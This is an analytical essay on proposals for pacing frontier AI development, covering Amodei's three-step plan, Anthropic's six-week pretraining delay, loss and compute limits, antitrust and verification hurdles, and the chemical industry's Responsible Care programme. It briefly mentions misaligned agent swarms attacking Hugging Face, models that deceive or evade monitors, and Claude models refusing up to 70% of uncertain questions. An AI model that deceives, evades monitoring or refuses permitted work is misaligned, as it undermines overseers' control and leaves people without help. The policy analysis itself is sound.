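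Investors add to the pressure. Twelve days before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By November it was preparing to go public. Nobody has shown that either event influenced its safety policy. But investors who buy at such prices are counting on rapid growth, and a company that stops training for six months must still pay for its data centres and staff.

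### Amodei's three-step plan

Amodei's plan followed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,000 staff of frontier developers signed in late July 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes the letter as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief listed Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

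In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

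1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would admit them, so that outsiders could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
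3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

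This plan fits with Amodei's older "Race to the Top" argument, in which a leading company's safe practices spread to its competitors. In his November essay, he described one way this happens. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits have done this, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

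He admitted to a tension in this strategy, because leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* objects that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is slow for a race. Meta also published it just before the deadline that companies had accepted at the Seoul summit, so this government deadline probably influenced Meta at least as much as Anthropic's example did.

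### Support and opposition

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's proposal. With his endorsement, Altman pledged to admit outside evaluators, which OpenAI has so far only partly done. Musk's record is a reason to be cautious about endorsements. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, then announced xAI that July. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, not any single company, should determine the pace of AI. That position is reasonable, but it commits OpenAI to little until a government acts.

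Opponents' most common objection is that China would catch up. Amodei shares this concern, which is partly why he opposes a complete halt. A second objection is that delay costs lives. Some of the strongest support for it comes from Amodei, who believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, delaying AI by a year could delay some of those cures by a year. He thinks the delay is worthwhile because a catastrophe would do more harm, but that judgment depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

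Critics also suspect self-interest, because an equal slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead. The race model suggests that this motive can coexist with concern for safety. A leader would gain from an agreement that lets it take more precautions without losing, but so would its rival.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) made the more practical complaint that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. He expected governments to attempt it eventually, and warned that they would adopt a flawed version if nobody had prepared a better one.

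### What the companies did after the essay

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) noted in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

Companies still kept releasing new models. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about two months after Amodei's essay. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Customers and investors could see no slowdown, but these dates don't prove that the companies ignored the proposal, because a company can release models often while slowing the work on their successors.

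On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before pretraining began.

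Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait is meant to give staff time to find a model's faults before they can carry over to its successor.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the pause would use up about half of it. This is the clearest case so far of a developer giving up some of its lead to slow down without a law or an agreement. But six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the pause.

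### Choosing what to limit

An agreement to slow down needs a number that everyone can measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which argued for comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 2 is like guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. In natural logarithms, a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

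Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. He proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

He also published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

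A limit on loss has the advantage of being a number. But as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. The second model would hit a per-token limit first, even though it predicts no better. Testers could largely fix this by scoring every model on the same passages and dividing total loss by the number of characters.

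Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it doesn't reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. The table shows his examples from OpenAI's models, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used in its November assessment.

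| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection was that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that can never write the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

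Third, if companies were held back in pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

These are good objections, but the first also applies to Anthropic's own delay, which postpones pretraining. Moving staff away from reinforcement learning only partly makes up for this.

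Kaplan proposed tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. A set of measurements would be harder to cheat than a single number, but also harder to agree on, because companies would have to decide how much weight to give each one. The speedup in AI research is also difficult to define, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research has shown.

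Other proposals limit what a company does, which avoids the need to measure a model's intelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor check the figures, and cap the share used to make models more capable, leaving the rest for customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, by a year. In September Anthropic had published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives its own measurements of how it allocates computing power, how much of its research AI does, and how well it oversees its agents.

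Another option is a compulsory wait before internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new model with an auditor, then use the model only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much stricter rule under which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Anthropic's 14 days are near the bottom of this range.

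| What to limit or track | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after pretraining | A single number, available early | Misses later training, and companies can distort it |
| Overall capability score | Covers all stages of training | Arrives only after training, and depends on the choice of tests |
| Ability to evade monitors | Directly relevant to losing control | A model may hide the ability during tests |
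| Speed-up of research by AI | Tracks recursive self-improvement | Hard to estimate, and much of the evidence is confidential |
| Computing power for capabilities work | An auditor can compare it with records | Companies may label capabilities research as safety research |
| Waiting time before internal use | Simple to state and to date | Doesn't limit how capable the next model is |

Under most of these limits, researchers would also keep finding better algorithms that their companies could not yet use, and the companies might apply them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues take this problem seriously but still favour a limit on loss, because a delay would provide more time and governments or companies could lift the limit gradually.

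Publishing measurements of progress may also have a drawback. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly how far it had progressed. In the race model, a team that discovers a competitor close behind has reason to cut its precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs, and companies would struggle to agree on a common limit without knowing one another's progress.

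### Obstacles to an agreement

Competition law is the first difficulty. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train a better model until 2028, a customer could argue that they had agreed to limit output.

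Developers who agree to slow down together might violate antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was unsafe. Courts usually look more favourably on narrower cooperation, such as sharing information about a security flaw.

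Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the sharpest form of this problem. It quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. A company making that offer needs to know whether a joint pause would be legal. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help companies decide how to cooperate on safety standards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that American policy could allow joint safety tests and information sharing without abandoning its main principles.

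Congress could solve the problem by exempting safety agreements from antitrust law or by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not forming a cartel. In the meantime, each company could adopt the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. An independent decision is legal, but if executives discussed the limit privately before announcing it, a court might conclude that they had agreed on it.

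Verifying a slowdown is also difficult, because a company might train a model secretly or describe capabilities research as safety work. Dean and Larsen concede in the full version of their proposal that their basic method of auditing computing power is not robust enough for this, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

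Better algorithms make this kind of checking harder. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that an agreement based on monitoring large computer clusters would therefore miss dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, inspectors would have to watch more computers as training required less computation.

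Cotra's deeper concern is that auditors have no settled method for checking whether a model is safe, though they can check whether a company trained one in November. A limit that ends when a model is "aligned" would be much harder to enforce than one that ends on a date. She thinks companies should first publish much more of their evidence about risk.

Any agreement also has to deal with companies that don't join. Google, Meta and SpaceX are not publicly known to have adopted a limit on capabilities, although senior people at Google and Meta signed the July letter. If four companies slowed down and a fifth did not, the fifth could take their customers and hire their impatient researchers. Amodei therefore wants governments to make at least some of these commitments compulsory.

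A law could bind all the American companies but not the Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most in most cases. A six-week delay would leave most of that lead, while a one-year slowdown would erase it if Chinese developers kept their present speed. Lifland and colleagues think Chinese developers would slow down too. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. This is plausible, but it becomes less so as Chinese developers make more discoveries themselves.

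The United States and China have taken one small step. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House moves in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps in an emergency, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is developing AI.

### Cooperation so far

The companies already cooperate in ways that demand less of them than slowing down would. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the forum does not limit what they build.

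In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results in August. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its alignment tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, refusing up to 70% of questions in one test, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

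The exercise showed that two rivals can examine each other's products without giving away their main secrets, though they had limited it to models that were already public. In late July 2025, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, saying that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, but it said it would keep access open for safety tests. Sharing test results would cause a company some embarrassment at most, while pacing would require it to give up part of its lead.

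### The chemical industry's experience

American chemical manufacturers started a joint programme called Responsible Care in 1989 to improve the industry's safety record. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

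Every member of the industry's trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme did not require outside checks, and at the time of the main study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

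King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. This let them compare companies that joined the programme with those that didn't.

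Members were no better than other companies at reducing their emissions. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, perhaps because membership protected their reputations. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress that probably had little to do with the programme.

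The study's measurements explained only a small part of the differences in improvement, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and the programme might have helped in other areas, such as preventing accidents. But King and Lenox had an advantage that people studying AI companies lack, because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions on the same scale whether or not they joined the programme.

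Responsible Care resembles several of the AI pledges, especially in letting companies set their own targets and assess their own progress. The White House accord improves on Responsible Care's original design by calling for outside auditors. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, lists impartial checks and pressure from a government or an independent organisation among the features of effective programmes. The chemical association later required its members to obtain outside certification, and King wrote that a federal report partly credited his and Lenox's research for the programme's improvement.

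American nuclear power companies had more success with an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox pointed out that it had few members, that regulation reduced competition between them, and that a government regulator could punish members that ignored the institute. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete much harder than the power companies did, and the United States has no regulator with clear legal power to shut down a training run.
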